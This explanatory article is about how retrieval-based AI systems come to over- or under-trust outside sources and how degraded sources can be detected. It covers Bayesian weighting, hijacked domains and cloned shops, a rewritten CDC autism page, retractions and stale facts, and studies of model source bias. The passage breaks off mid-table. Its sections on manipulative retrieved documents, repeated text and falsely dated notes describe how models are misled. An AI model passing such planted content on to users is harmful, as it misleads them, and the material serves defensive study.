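# How AI systems that rely on outside sources lose trust in them, and how to detect a source that has gone bad

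## Background: sources, reliability and trust

Many AI systems answer questions using material they look up when asked. A chatbot with web search reads a handful of pages before it replies, a company's help assistant reads the product manuals, and a research agent (a program that plans and runs a long search on its own) may read a hundred papers. The language model inside such a system has some knowledge from training, but much of the answer comes from sources that other people wrote. The system therefore gives each source some weight, even if its designers never chose one.

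A source is anything a system can attribute claims to and keep a record on, such as a website, publisher, author, database, software tool or another AI agent. A source can become less reliable, for example when a newspaper changes owners or a database stops being updated, and a system that relies on it may continue to trust it as much as before. A system can also make the opposite mistake and gradually lose trust in a source that is still reliable, after a run of chance errors or a campaign against the source. Both mistakes are hard to catch because the system can't measure a source's reliability directly and has to estimate it from the claims it has managed to check.

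### How a retrieving system works

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means having a language model answer from documents fetched for the question. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who joined two parts. The first, a retriever, worked on a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. It turned every passage, and every incoming question, into a list of numbers, such that a question and a passage likely to answer it got similar lists, and it picked out the few passages that matched best. The second part, a language model, wrote the answer with those passages in front of it. In one version of the system the probability of an answer was roughly

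P(answer | question) ≈ sum over retrieved passages of P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The first factor under the sum is the weight of a passage, which depends only on how well the passage matches the question. The formula has no term for who wrote it. This mattered little in 2020, when every passage came from the same encyclopedia. Lewis and colleagues also showed that swapping in a different copy of Wikipedia updated the system's answers without new training. This is a large part of the appeal of retrieval, but it also means that the answers get worse when the documents do.

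Systems that search the open web work in a loop. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to three actions. "Search" sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short snippet. "Fetch" opens one address and returns the page. "Stop" ends the search, and the agent writes its answer from the evidence it has gathered. One agent in the paper's tests averaged 42 to 62 steps per task, depending on the question set. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, adds a planning stage at the start, which breaks a question into smaller ones, and a memory that carries findings from step to step.

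Search engine users could look down a list of links and skip the dubious ones. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* that an assistant composing a single answer takes that list away. More people now get information this way. In a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, summarised by the University of Oxford, 10% used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7%. Agents that run for days or weeks return to the same sources, store what they find and build on it, so a source that goes bad in the first week can affect many conclusions before a person looks at any of them.

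### Reliability, credibility and trust

Three words that everyday speech mixes up need separate meanings.

A source's reliability is the share of its claims on a given subject that are true. It is a fact about the source whether or not anyone has measured it, and it can change over time. It can also vary by subject, as when a weather service is excellent on tomorrow's rain but poor on energy policy.

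Credibility is how believable a source appears from its name, style, ratings and reputation. A source can remain credible even as it becomes less reliable.

Trust is the system's estimate of a source's reliability. It shows in how much weight the system gives the source's claims and how often it checks them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* draws a similar distinction for people: trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person one trusts. So trust can be justified and still misplaced. A system that relies on a source with an excellent record the day after that source goes bad has made no error of reasoning. Many philosophers think trust between people takes more than a good estimate of risk, because you may feel betrayed when a friend lets you down but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. For software that evaluates documents, the thin sense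 of trust is enough: an estimate of the risk in relying on something.

A polished answer is poor evidence of sound sources, as Einarsson and colleagues' study of an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union shows. Before Iceland's planned referendum of August 2026, five reviewers with a background in European affairs read 187 answers that the service's AI had built from open web search. They flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the answers (35%), and four flags in five were for untrustworthiness. The answers with flagged sources addressed the question about as often as the rest (90% against 93%) and did not differ significantly in how well they read. They did score lower on whether their sources were relevant (33% passed, against 81% of the others), but this is close to true by definition, since irrelevance was one of the grounds for a flag. The reviewers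 also found fewer of them fit to publish after minor edits (47% against 81%). The reviewers mostly objected to the type of page (partisan outlets, opinion columns, secondary reports) and did not count how many of an outlet's claims were true, so the flags measure credibility in the eyes of informed readers, which is only a clue to reliability.

### Where a judgement about sources can enter

A system can use its trust in a source at four points: when it ranks documents, reads them, combines them into an answer, and stores what it learned.

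Commercial search engines take some account of authority and freshness, according to Shi and colleagues, while a standard RAG system ranks by similarity alone. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tried the simplest fix, which is to multiply the similarity score by a weight for the type of source. They gave peer-reviewed work 0.95, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. A blog post with a similarity of 0.80 then scores 0.40 and ranks below a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of 0.60, which scores 0.57. On 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of deliberately misleading ones fell much less, from 0.32 to 0.28, and rose on two questions. The test was tiny, the weights were set by hand, and the misleading documents were labelled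 with their true source type, which a real attacker would not do. The method also gives every source of the same type the same weight, so the best and worst blogs both get 0.50.

At the reading stage, the agent decides which results to open and how carefully to read them. A simple way to guide its choice is to list preferred websites in the prompt. Einarsson and colleagues ran the same 287 questions with and without a list of trusted domains, and found that the list raised the share of citations to those domains only from 12% to 21%. This figure measures how closely the model followed the instruction, and pages off the list may still be good. Yu and colleagues found agents relying on the snippets in search results without opening the pages. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a self-hosted research system with a modest remedy, which is to note with each citation whether the system read the full text,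 the abstract or only a snippet.

Reading is also the natural time to check a claim. A verification agent is a program, often itself a language model with search, that checks claims taken from sources and records how each source does. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, divides the checking into five steps borrowed from human fact-checkers: pick the claims worth checking, look for outside evidence, examine the source, decide whether the claim holds, and explain the decision to the user. An experiment in the same paper suggests why it is useful to keep records on sources. Schlichtkrull gave 19 language models 60 invented cases in which a search had turned up a manipulative document, and counted how often each model passed the content on to the user. With no help, the models did so in 62% to 98% of cases. A fact-check of the claim reduced the range to 3% to 77%, and a warning about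 the source reduced it to 0% to 50%. The warning worked better than the fact-check for every model. However, the experiment supplied the warning, whereas a working system has to produce its own at the right time.

After reading its sources, the system has to combine what they say. Shi and colleagues describe methods that give evidence from more credible sources a higher score when sources conflict. Without such methods, agents may combine sources more crudely. Yu and colleagues looked for cases where an agent overlooked a conflict between sources or relied too heavily on one source, often one it had encountered early or in a prominent place. They found such cases in 10 of 100 reports from one research system and 23 of 100 from another. The counts are rough because a language model did the labelling.

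Memory gets the least attention of the four, though it may matter most for a long-running agent. Shi and colleagues report that some memory systems delete outdated facts, while others keep them but mark them as no longer valid. Either method can deal with a source that has gone bad if the memory recorded which source each fact came from. Otherwise, the system can't find the facts that need rechecking.

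### Four cases

Reliability can hold or fall, and trust can hold or fall, which gives four combinations.

| | Trust stays high | Trust falls |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability stays high | Both hold: the system uses a good source | Undeserved distrust: the system neglects a good source |
| Reliability falls | Stale trust: the system keeps using a source that has gone bad | Both fall: the system backs away from a bad source |

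The two cells where trust matches reliability need no repair. The other two are familiar from research on people and machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, apply both terms to automated cars. A driver who trusts the car too much puts people in danger, and one who trusts it too little keeps hold of the wheel when the automation would have driven more safely. Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of degree, and so are the mismatches in the table. If a source slips from 90% to 88% while trust stays at 90%, that is technically stale trust, but the gap is hardly large enough to justify an alarm.

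A system can tell the two cells on the left apart only by checking, because trust is high in both and the documents arrive in the same format under the same name. Undeserved distrust is hard to correct for a different reason, which is that a system that stops using a source also stops collecting evidence about it. A small version of this occurred in a test by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, who let the weights adjust after each question according to how the retrieved documents performed. The types of source that never reached the top five kept their starting weights, since the system had observed nothing about them. A good source with a low starting weight could keep it indefinitely.

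### How much a report should count

To put numbers on the damage takes one piece of probability, Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a claim mean a probability of 9/10, or 90%. Suppose a source reports that a yes/no claim is true, and suppose it is right with probability r whichever way the truth lies. Then

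odds after the report = odds before the report × r / (1 − r)

Agreement between reliable, independent sources is strong evidence. If a claim starts at even odds (1 to 1, or 50%) and a source that is right 90% of the time confirms it, the confirmation multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. If a second source, also right 90% of the time, independently confirms the claim, the odds are multiplied by 9 again and reach 81 to 1, or 98.8%.

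If both sources fall to 60% accuracy but the system still rates them at 90%, it multiplies the odds by 9 for each source and gives a claim they agree on a 98.8% probability. The correct multiplier is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 per source, which gives odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The system is therefore wrong about three times in ten when the sources agree, while its estimate implies about one error in 80. Undeserved distrust causes the opposite error. If both sources are still right 90% of the time but the system rates them at 60%, it gives a 69% probability to claims that should get 98.8%.

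The starting odds also matter. A claim that seemed only 10% likely starts at odds of 1 to 9. One report from a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies those odds by 9, making them even, so a surprising claim needs more than one good source. Multiplying the odds for each report is valid only if the sources err independently. If the second source merely copied the first, its report adds nothing, and a claim that was 90% likely after the first report should stay at 90%.

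The later calculations use the example of an assistant that regularly draws on one source. Its verification agent has checked 200 of the source's claims and found 190 of them true, which is 95%, and the assistant trusts the source accordingly. Then, without notice, the source's reliability drops to 80%, so one claim in five is false instead of one in twenty. The source's name, the look of its pages and its record of 190 out of 200 stay the same. If a claim was equally likely to be true or false before the source reported it, the report should now raise the odds that it is true to 4 to 1, but the assistant still puts them at 19 to 1.

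## How a source's reliability falls

A source's reliability can drop from 95% to 80%, as in the example, for several reasons. New owners may take over a website's address, or the old owners may start publishing unedited text. An official body may come under new leadership. A source may also stay the same while its claims go out of date. The text a system retrieves often doesn't show that any of this has happened, but most of these changes leave traces elsewhere, which the alarms described later depend on.

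| What happens | What looks the same | Where the change shows |
|---|---|---|
| A domain lapses or changes hands, and a new owner reuses it | Address, name, old links to the site | New registration details, a spell offline, a switch of topics |
| Scammers clone a shop | Name, logo, layout, photos | A different address with a recent registration date |
| A site imitates a local newspaper | A town's name, a newspaper's layout | No print history, no local staff, one owner behind many similar sites |
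| A publisher turns to unedited AI text | Address, brand, house style | Far more articles per day, more corrections |
| New leadership rewrites an official page | Address, agency name, sometimes the headings | Saved older copies, conflict with the agency's other pages |
| A journal retracts a paper | Title, authors, copies held elsewhere | A retraction notice, an entry in a public database |
| A page vanishes | Citations to it | An error message or a redirect |
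| A tool's backend changes | Name, commands, output format | Different answers to the same test questions |

### Addresses that change hands

Internet domains are rented, and someone else can take one over if the owner stops paying for it or sells it. The new owner inherits whatever trust readers, search engines and AI systems had in the address. If 190 of the site's 200 past claims were true, that record reflects only the accuracy of the people who used to run it.

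AI systems can make abandoned addresses more valuable to criminals, because chatbots sometimes recommend them. For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. It collected 2,905 responses containing 20,706 links, and 1.7% of the responses included malicious links. In Netcraft's 2025 test, the wrong links had mostly led to domains that were unclaimed or parked (registered, but with no real site). By June 2026, they led to working sites run by attackers. This doesn't prove that attackers bought the same addresses that chatbots had recommended by mistake, but buying them would be cheap.

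### Copies of real shops

Scammers can exploit a familiar brand name without controlling the brand's old web address. The British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley collapsed financially and became part of Next, a larger chain. Okpanachi writes in *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results* that people kept searching for the brand, and scammers built websites that looked like the original. TechSpot reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found links in ChatGPT's shopping results to clones of Russell & Bromley and of Dunelm, a home furnishings retailer. The sites accepted orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details.

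A cloned site can fool a system that identifies sources by the name on the page. A system that keeps its records by web address has no record for the clone and no reason to trust it. Cloning probably works best when the real shop has closed, since the genuine site no longer competes with the copies for the top result. Scammers can also produce copies more cheaply than before, and according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, AI agents that buy things for people often can't tell the copies from real stores.

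The same method works outside shopping. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) links to a checker for hijacked journals, which are sites that pose as scientific journals. Imitation local newspapers rely on the town paper's reputation. The section on testing covers NewsGuard's audit of partisan sites, which deals with a related problem.

Podqi, a company that sells brands protection against counterfeits, ran the largest test of how often AI services pass on bad shopping addresses. In September 2026 it asked three chatbots the same questions about 151 brands, including where to buy their products online and which regional websites the brands had. Risky sites turned up in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Podqi's chief executive told The Verge that shoppers should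 verify a site before entering card details.

Podqi counted shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains as risky. An abandoned domain is harmless while it is inactive, but Antipov (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* that scammers can take it over later, so that an answer a chatbot gave months ago leads to a working fake shop.

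The headline percentages include every answer that mentioned a risky site, even with a warning. Antipov reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds, and about 9% contained a risky site. Of those, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% advised against it. Roughly one answer in 20 therefore recommended a risky site (9% × 57% ≈ 5%). Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery (16%), and the chatbots sometimes made up regional shops for a brand. In one answer, Perplexity presented an unrelated site as the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

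These figures may soon be out of date, since the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within a single month. Podqi also wrote the questions and did not follow real shoppers, so the test can't show how many people clicked or lost money, and the company has a commercial interest in making the danger look large. Google and OpenAI told reporters that they were still improving their protections, while Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests. The main weakness for understanding how sources go bad is that the percentages combine the three kinds of site, so they don't show how many of the risky addresses were once good.

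### An official page under new direction

Many people and systems use the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, as a reference. On November 19, 2025, the CDC replaced its page on autism and vaccines. The old page opened by stating that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to The Spokesman-Review. The new page begins, "The claim 'vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim". The CDC's stated reason is that studies have not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. It also says that health authorities have ignored studies that support a link.

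The CDC belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned against vaccines for many years. The department's communications director, Andrew Nixon, told Axios that the CDC's website update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science" (*CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link*, 2025). Children's Health Defense, a group that Kennedy founded, praised the change.

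Medical organisations and researchers objected strongly, as FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025) documents. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said that more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, had found no link between vaccines and autism. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican physician who had voted for Kennedy's appointment, wrote that any statement to the contrary was wrong and made Americans sicker. Former CDC leaders and current officials told reporters that the agency's career staff had no part in the rewrite.

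The dispute is partly about the burden of proof. The new page points out that no study has shown that seven infant vaccines do not cause autism. Researchers reply that no study can prove the complete absence of an effect. Scientists can only keep looking, and they have examined most of these vaccines in some way, though not always individually. The page also uses its evidence selectively. It cites two items from the supplement to a Danish study of 1.2 million children whose main result was no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism. The study's secondary analyses included more than 540 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 27 of them would look like real effects by chance (540 × 0.05), even if aluminium did nothing. On this evidence, the page became less reliable. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports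 that by August 2026 Kennedy's own research had still not produced evidence of a link.

The page kept its government domain and its heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", now with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the heading remains because of an agreement with Cassidy, who had made keeping it a condition of supporting Kennedy. An agent that reads only headings or search snippets, as Yu and colleagues found some agents do, could therefore conclude the opposite of what the text below argues.

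Anyone who compared copies of the page could see the change. The website of the Association of University Centers on Disabilities holds a printout of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), made on August 7, 2025, with the old finding of no link between autism and any vaccine ingredient. Other CDC and Food and Drug Administration pages still stated that vaccines have no link to autism, as HealthDay noted, so the government's websites contradicted each other. The CDC changed the page again in July 2026. Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* that the new version still described the old claim as not evidence-based.

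A system that judged sources only by type of website would miss a change like this one. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI search system of the Chinese company Baidu. The system gives government websites the highest of four authority levels and lets them pass its source check automatically. It checks factual claims separately and rates each page by its worst result, so it might still catch a rewritten page. The case also shows why it helps to keep separate records of a source's reliability for each subject. The change to one page on autism is weak evidence about the agency's figures on other subjects, such as food poisoning, though it is a good reason to check them.

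### Publishers, papers and tools

A publisher can lower its standards without changing its name. Landymore first reported that CNET, a long-established technology news site, had used AI to produce articles containing many factual errors and plagiarised passages. CNET published these articles under the same brand as its human reporters' work. AI text like this also fills up search results, a separate problem covered later under copying.

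The average for the whole publisher can hide where the trouble lies. Suppose a publisher's human-edited articles are still right 95% of the time, but 60% of its claims now come from AI text that is right 70% of the time. Its overall reliability is then

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.80

This is the same fall to 80% as in the running example. A system that keeps a single score for the publisher would trust the AI text too much and the reporters too little. Separate records for each author or section would avoid this, if the publisher labels its articles honestly.

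Scientific papers are different because their text rarely changes after publication. When a journal retracts a paper, it withdraws its backing for claims that may have been wrong from the start. The paper is no less reliable than before, but the reason for trusting it has gone. In August 2026 a journal retracted a 2024 study that had suggested vaccines might be behind some of the excess deaths of the COVID years. Other scientists had criticised the study as misleading when it appeared (Kovac, *Major COVID study that fueled vaccine skepticism retracted over ‘misinformation’*). The retraction came only weeks after the study's author had testified before the US Senate (IFLScience, *COVID Excess Deaths Study Retracted By Journal For Misinformation*, 2026).

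During those two years, a system that relied on the journal's approval had no official signal that anything was wrong, although the published criticism was a warning. After the retraction, the system can look the paper up in a public database of retracted work, which Retraction Watch links to. But articles and reports that cited the study carry no retraction notice, and neither do the notes that an AI agent stored after reading it. A claim can also persist for decades after its source is discredited. The idea that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism began with a fraudulent study by the British researcher Andrew Wakefield. The study was retracted, but the CDC's new page again casts doubt on the evidence against the idea.

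Pages that disappear cause less confusion than pages that change, because the request fails and the system can detect the failure. The danger is that the system may keep using a claim it has stored but can no longer check at the source. A missing page is not evidence that its claims were false, since pages can also disappear when a site is reorganised or a small organisation runs out of money.

Tools are the hardest sources to watch from outside. An assistant that calls a search service or a database works with a name and a format for questions and answers, and the tool's operator can replace everything behind them, as Lewis and colleagues did with their copy of Wikipedia. More recently, *The Proof*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, examined the searches that ChatGPT runs while researching a question. With ChatGPT 5.5, these searches began to include the names of particular companies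 and people, where the older model had searched for phrases such as "top GEO agencies" (GEO is the business of getting brands into AI answers). This is one agency's observation, and its own name was in one of the new searches. It suggests that a program that uses ChatGPT as a research tool could start drawing on different sources overnight without any change to the program itself, though it isn't evidence that the answers got worse. The program's operator can check for changes by asking the tool a fixed set of questions every week and comparing the answers.

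### New pages with old information

A source can also become unreliable even if nobody changes it. A page of tax rates that was accurate last year is wrong this year if the rates have changed. Search engines try to handle this by ranking recent pages higher, but a recently published page can contain old information.

Zhong and colleagues separate the two. Publication time is when a page went up. Content time is the time that its information describes. They then compare content time with an expiry time, the point before which information no longer applies to the question:

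margin = content time − expiry time

If the margin is negative, the information has expired. A page's publication date can be far from the date its information describes. Suppose a city raises its parking fee on July 1, 2026, and someone asks an assistant in December what parking costs. The expiry time is July 1, since information about earlier fees is out of date. A travel blog published a parking guide on November 20, 2026, but copied the fee from a list dated March 1, 2025, so its margin is minus 487 days. The city published a notice on June 1, 2026 with the fee that applies from July 1, so the notice has a margin of zero and is still correct. A system that prefers recent pages would choose the blog's outdated fee because the guide is nearly six months newer than the notice.

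Both dates are hard to find. To estimate content time, Baidu's system uses a language model to search the page for clues, then the web if the page has too few. It has to distinguish the date of the information from the dates of updates, quotations and reposts. To set expiry times, the system first picks out questions where old information would do harm. A language model then proposes a cutoff date for each question, based on the top-ranking pages, their publication dates and the authority of their sources. If the cutoff is still uncertain after a second check, a person decides. The system stores the cutoffs in a dictionary, so looking one up takes almost no time when a user asks.

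On its own, the dictionary compares the cutoff with a page's publication date, so in the parking example it would reject the city's correct notice, published a month before the change, and accept the blog. Zhong and colleagues call this part an approximation and use content time for the final decision. Their system can date a page's information to the day, but it can't yet work out the full period a rule was in force or which version replaced which.

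### How fast facts expire

Often nobody knows when a fact changed, or whether it has. In that case a system can let its confidence fade with time, faster for some facts than for others. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, give each retrieved fact the weight

weight = q × c × exp(−β × age)

Here q is the reliability of the source, c is how well the fact fits the question, and β sets how fast this type of fact goes stale. The last factor starts at 1 and halves every 0.693/β units of time as the fact ages. If β is 0, it stays at 1.

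Chronofy's motivating example is a patient with two blood potassium readings, a normal one from yesterday and a low one from six months ago. A retrieval system that uses only similarity may give them equal weight. When Syed and colleagues fitted β to the records of 100 hospital patients, they got 0.05 for laboratory results, 0.001 for prescriptions and 0 for diagnoses. They don't state the unit of time. If it is days, the age factor is as follows.

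| Type of fact | β per day | After 1 day | After 30 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.0001 |
| Prescription | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Diagnosis | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yesterday's potassium reading then counts about 7,700 times as much as the old one, while a six-month-old prescription keeps most of its weight. A value of β means little without its unit. If the unit were hours, a laboratory result would lose half its weight in 14 hours instead of 14 days.

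Syed and colleagues justify the exponential curve by modelling a quantity that wanders at random while a steady pull of strength κ (kappa) draws it back towards its average. In this model, the correlation between an old measurement and today's value is exp(−κ × age). The share of today's variation that the old measurement explains is the square of that correlation, exp(−2κ × age), so β = 2κ. Many facts, such as who a company's chief executive is, change abruptly instead of wandering. The same curve still applies if such a fact has a constant chance β of changing on any given day, because exp(−β × age) is then the probability that it hasn't changed yet.

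The fitted values are less convincing as measures of how long facts last. Early in the paper, Syed and colleagues suggest a β of about 5 for vital signs such as pulse, which change by the minute, but the fitted value was 0.001. That would mean a pulse reading stays useful fifty times as long as a blood test, which makes no medical sense. The fitting probably selected the β that ranked records best in a retrieval test, which does not measure how long a fact stays true. The best value for political events was 10 on one dataset and between 0.3 and 0.6 on another. A designer who wants to use the formula would have to refit β on local data.

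In the experiments, simply preferring new material made results worse. One experiment used 330,827 questions about world events and scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the list. The score was 0.197 with no allowance for age, 0.293 with the best β, and only 0.105 when the system ranked by newness alone. On 897 questions about news stories, with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the answers, 45.0% of answers were correct with ordinary similarity search and 38.1% with a preference for the newest passages. Preferring passages close to the date that the question was about raised the figure to 48.8%, but the researchers supplied that date. When the system had to work out the date from the question, it found one for only 37.8% of the questions, and accuracy was 45.9%, barely better than without dates.

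Fading also can't account for a sudden change, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. With a β of 0.001 per day, a ten-day-old statement of a rule keeps 99% of its weight even if the rule changed yesterday. A cutoff date like Baidu's works well here, provided somebody has noticed the change.

Outdated claims can also make a good source look as if it has gone bad. Take the source with 190 true claims out of 200, and suppose that each true claim has a 0.1% chance per day of going out of date. After 180 days, about 84% of the 190, or 159 claims, are still true. A verification agent that rechecked all 200 claims then would find 79% of them true, close to the result for a source whose accuracy had dropped to 80%. Yet the source's new claims could be as accurate as ever. To distinguish outdated claims from a drop in accuracy, the agent has to store a date with each claim and check whether the claim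 was true at that time.

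## Deciding how far to trust a source at the start

The assistant in the running example could draw on 200 checked claims. It has none for a new source, but it still has to give the first page some weight. If the designer does nothing, the language model relies on what it learned about the source in training. This takes no extra work and covers almost every well-known source. The designer could instead use ratings from people who have examined the source and who give reasons that others can check. An approved list is stricter and keeps out most bad sources from the first day. Finally, the designer could start every new source at the same neutral level, which requires no one's opinion but relies entirely on later checks to separate good sources from bad ones.

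### The model's own leanings

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which sources sway a model, using made-up facts and sources. They showed 13 openly available models two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The model had to pick one, first with no sources named and then with a source attached to each table. They measured the model's preference for a source by how much the probability of picking its table changed. If a model gave table A 50% without sources and 65% once A was attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, its preference for the agency was 15 percentage points.

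Across 7,440 such pairs, the models generally ranked government sources first and newspapers second, with named individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

This ranking is a reasonable first guess, but repetition can easily overturn it. When Schuster and colleagues repeated the social media user's table word for word under the same name, every model switched from preferring the government's version to preferring the user's. The repeat shifted the preference by 30 points on average, nearly as much as adding a second user who agreed (34 points). When the two users shared a single table, so the text appeared only once, the shift was just 6 points. The models responded far more to repeated text than to the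 number of people behind it.

The experiment had no right answers, so it can't show whether the models gave government sources too much or too little weight. It measured credibility, which the CDC page kept after it was rewritten.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models on articles from real news outlets. For each of 3,855 news events, the models chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices changed with the names, and they favoured right-leaning articles labelled with a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name.

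In the same study, the models' leanings varied sensibly by subject, which is some evidence in their favour. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health and 19% when it was about computer vision. A single score per source would not capture that difference. The models were less sensible about names. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle, which is close to chance.

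Song, Park and colleagues ran the most realistic of these tests in *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026). Twelve models, including several released in 2026, ran their own web searches for 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. The researchers compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated the order so that each result appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others, and they mostly agreed on which. For example, ten preferred Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

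Song and colleagues then looked at cases where the agent picked exactly one of two results, and one result met one fewer requirement than the other. If the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent picked the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and subjects). When the sites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. When the models had no clear preference between the sites, it did so 19% of the time.

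Some of this may be good judgement. Another model had decided which requirements each result met, using only its title and a snippet, and an agent might prefer a shop for sound reasons that the snippet doesn't mention. But when the researchers swapped the site names and left the results otherwise unchanged, a favoured name by itself raised the chance of selection by 19 to 65 percentage points in shopping and 9 to 21 points for research papers.

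### Whether a prompt can remove the preference

Telling a model to ignore the source does little. Khan and colleagues instructed their models not to favour any outlet, but the preference barely changed or even grew. Schuster and colleagues asked theirs to assess each source's credibility and disregard repetition, which helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training combined with a prompt about credibility worked better for one small model. It cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

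Song and colleagues found a more practical remedy after noticing that agents filled gaps with assumptions. If a result gave no price, an agent might pick a favoured shop because that shop is usually cheap. When both products showed the same price, all five models tested chose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 points. A general instruction that the web address has nothing to do with price changed the result by about one point in either direction. Telling the model that the other shop is usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false.

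A further experiment shows one way such leanings can arise. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and found that three models chose about evenly between the shops in a pair. The researchers then trained the models on 5,000 choices in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards the models chose that shop in 70% to 75% of new cases, even though both products were now equally good. A preference learned this way is a kind of track record, and it may have been accurate when training ended. But it has no date, and nobody can look up the cases behind it. If the shop gets worse a month later, the model will still tend to favor it.

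### Labels, dates and claimed authority

The text around a piece of information also affects how a model responds to it. Hu and Ramachandran tested this in *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) with outdated notes like those an assistant might keep in its memory. In one scenario, an old note puts a meeting in Room A, but the calendar, which is always right, puts it in Room B. Without the note, models of four sizes answered correctly at least 98% of the time.

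The researchers then varied four features of the note in all 16 combinations. The table gives the average change in how often the smallest and largest models acted on the outdated note, in percentage points. (Model size is in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

| Change to the outdated note | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the label that marks it as a note | +23 | +32 |
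| Date it later than the calendar entry | +26 | +56 |
| Give it an official-sounding source | +13 | +14 |
| Put it first instead of last | +22 | −11 |

The date mattered most for the larger model, which never followed a plain outdated note but always followed the most convincing version. A date one day later than the calendar's was enough to cause this change. The larger models could read the dates correctly, which seems to be why they were misled, since a model must be able to compare two dates to be misled by them. The same weakness could lead a model to trust the travel blog with the old parking fee, because its page is newer than the city's notice.

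Claimed authority had a small effect here, but Schuster and colleagues found a clear preference for government sources. This may be because the official-sounding note competed with a calendar that already counted as authoritative, while their earlier test compared a government agency with an ordinary social media user.

A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings made results worse. Labelling every item with its true source and date raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95%, but the smallest model reached only 79%. Removing the outdated item before the model saw it brought all four models to between 95% and 100%. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, the comparison favours resolving conflicts in the surrounding software, where the designer can inspect the rule,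 over leaving them to the model.

### Ratings by outsiders

NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate news sites, scores each site from 0 to 100. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria, and a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish significant false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
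| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
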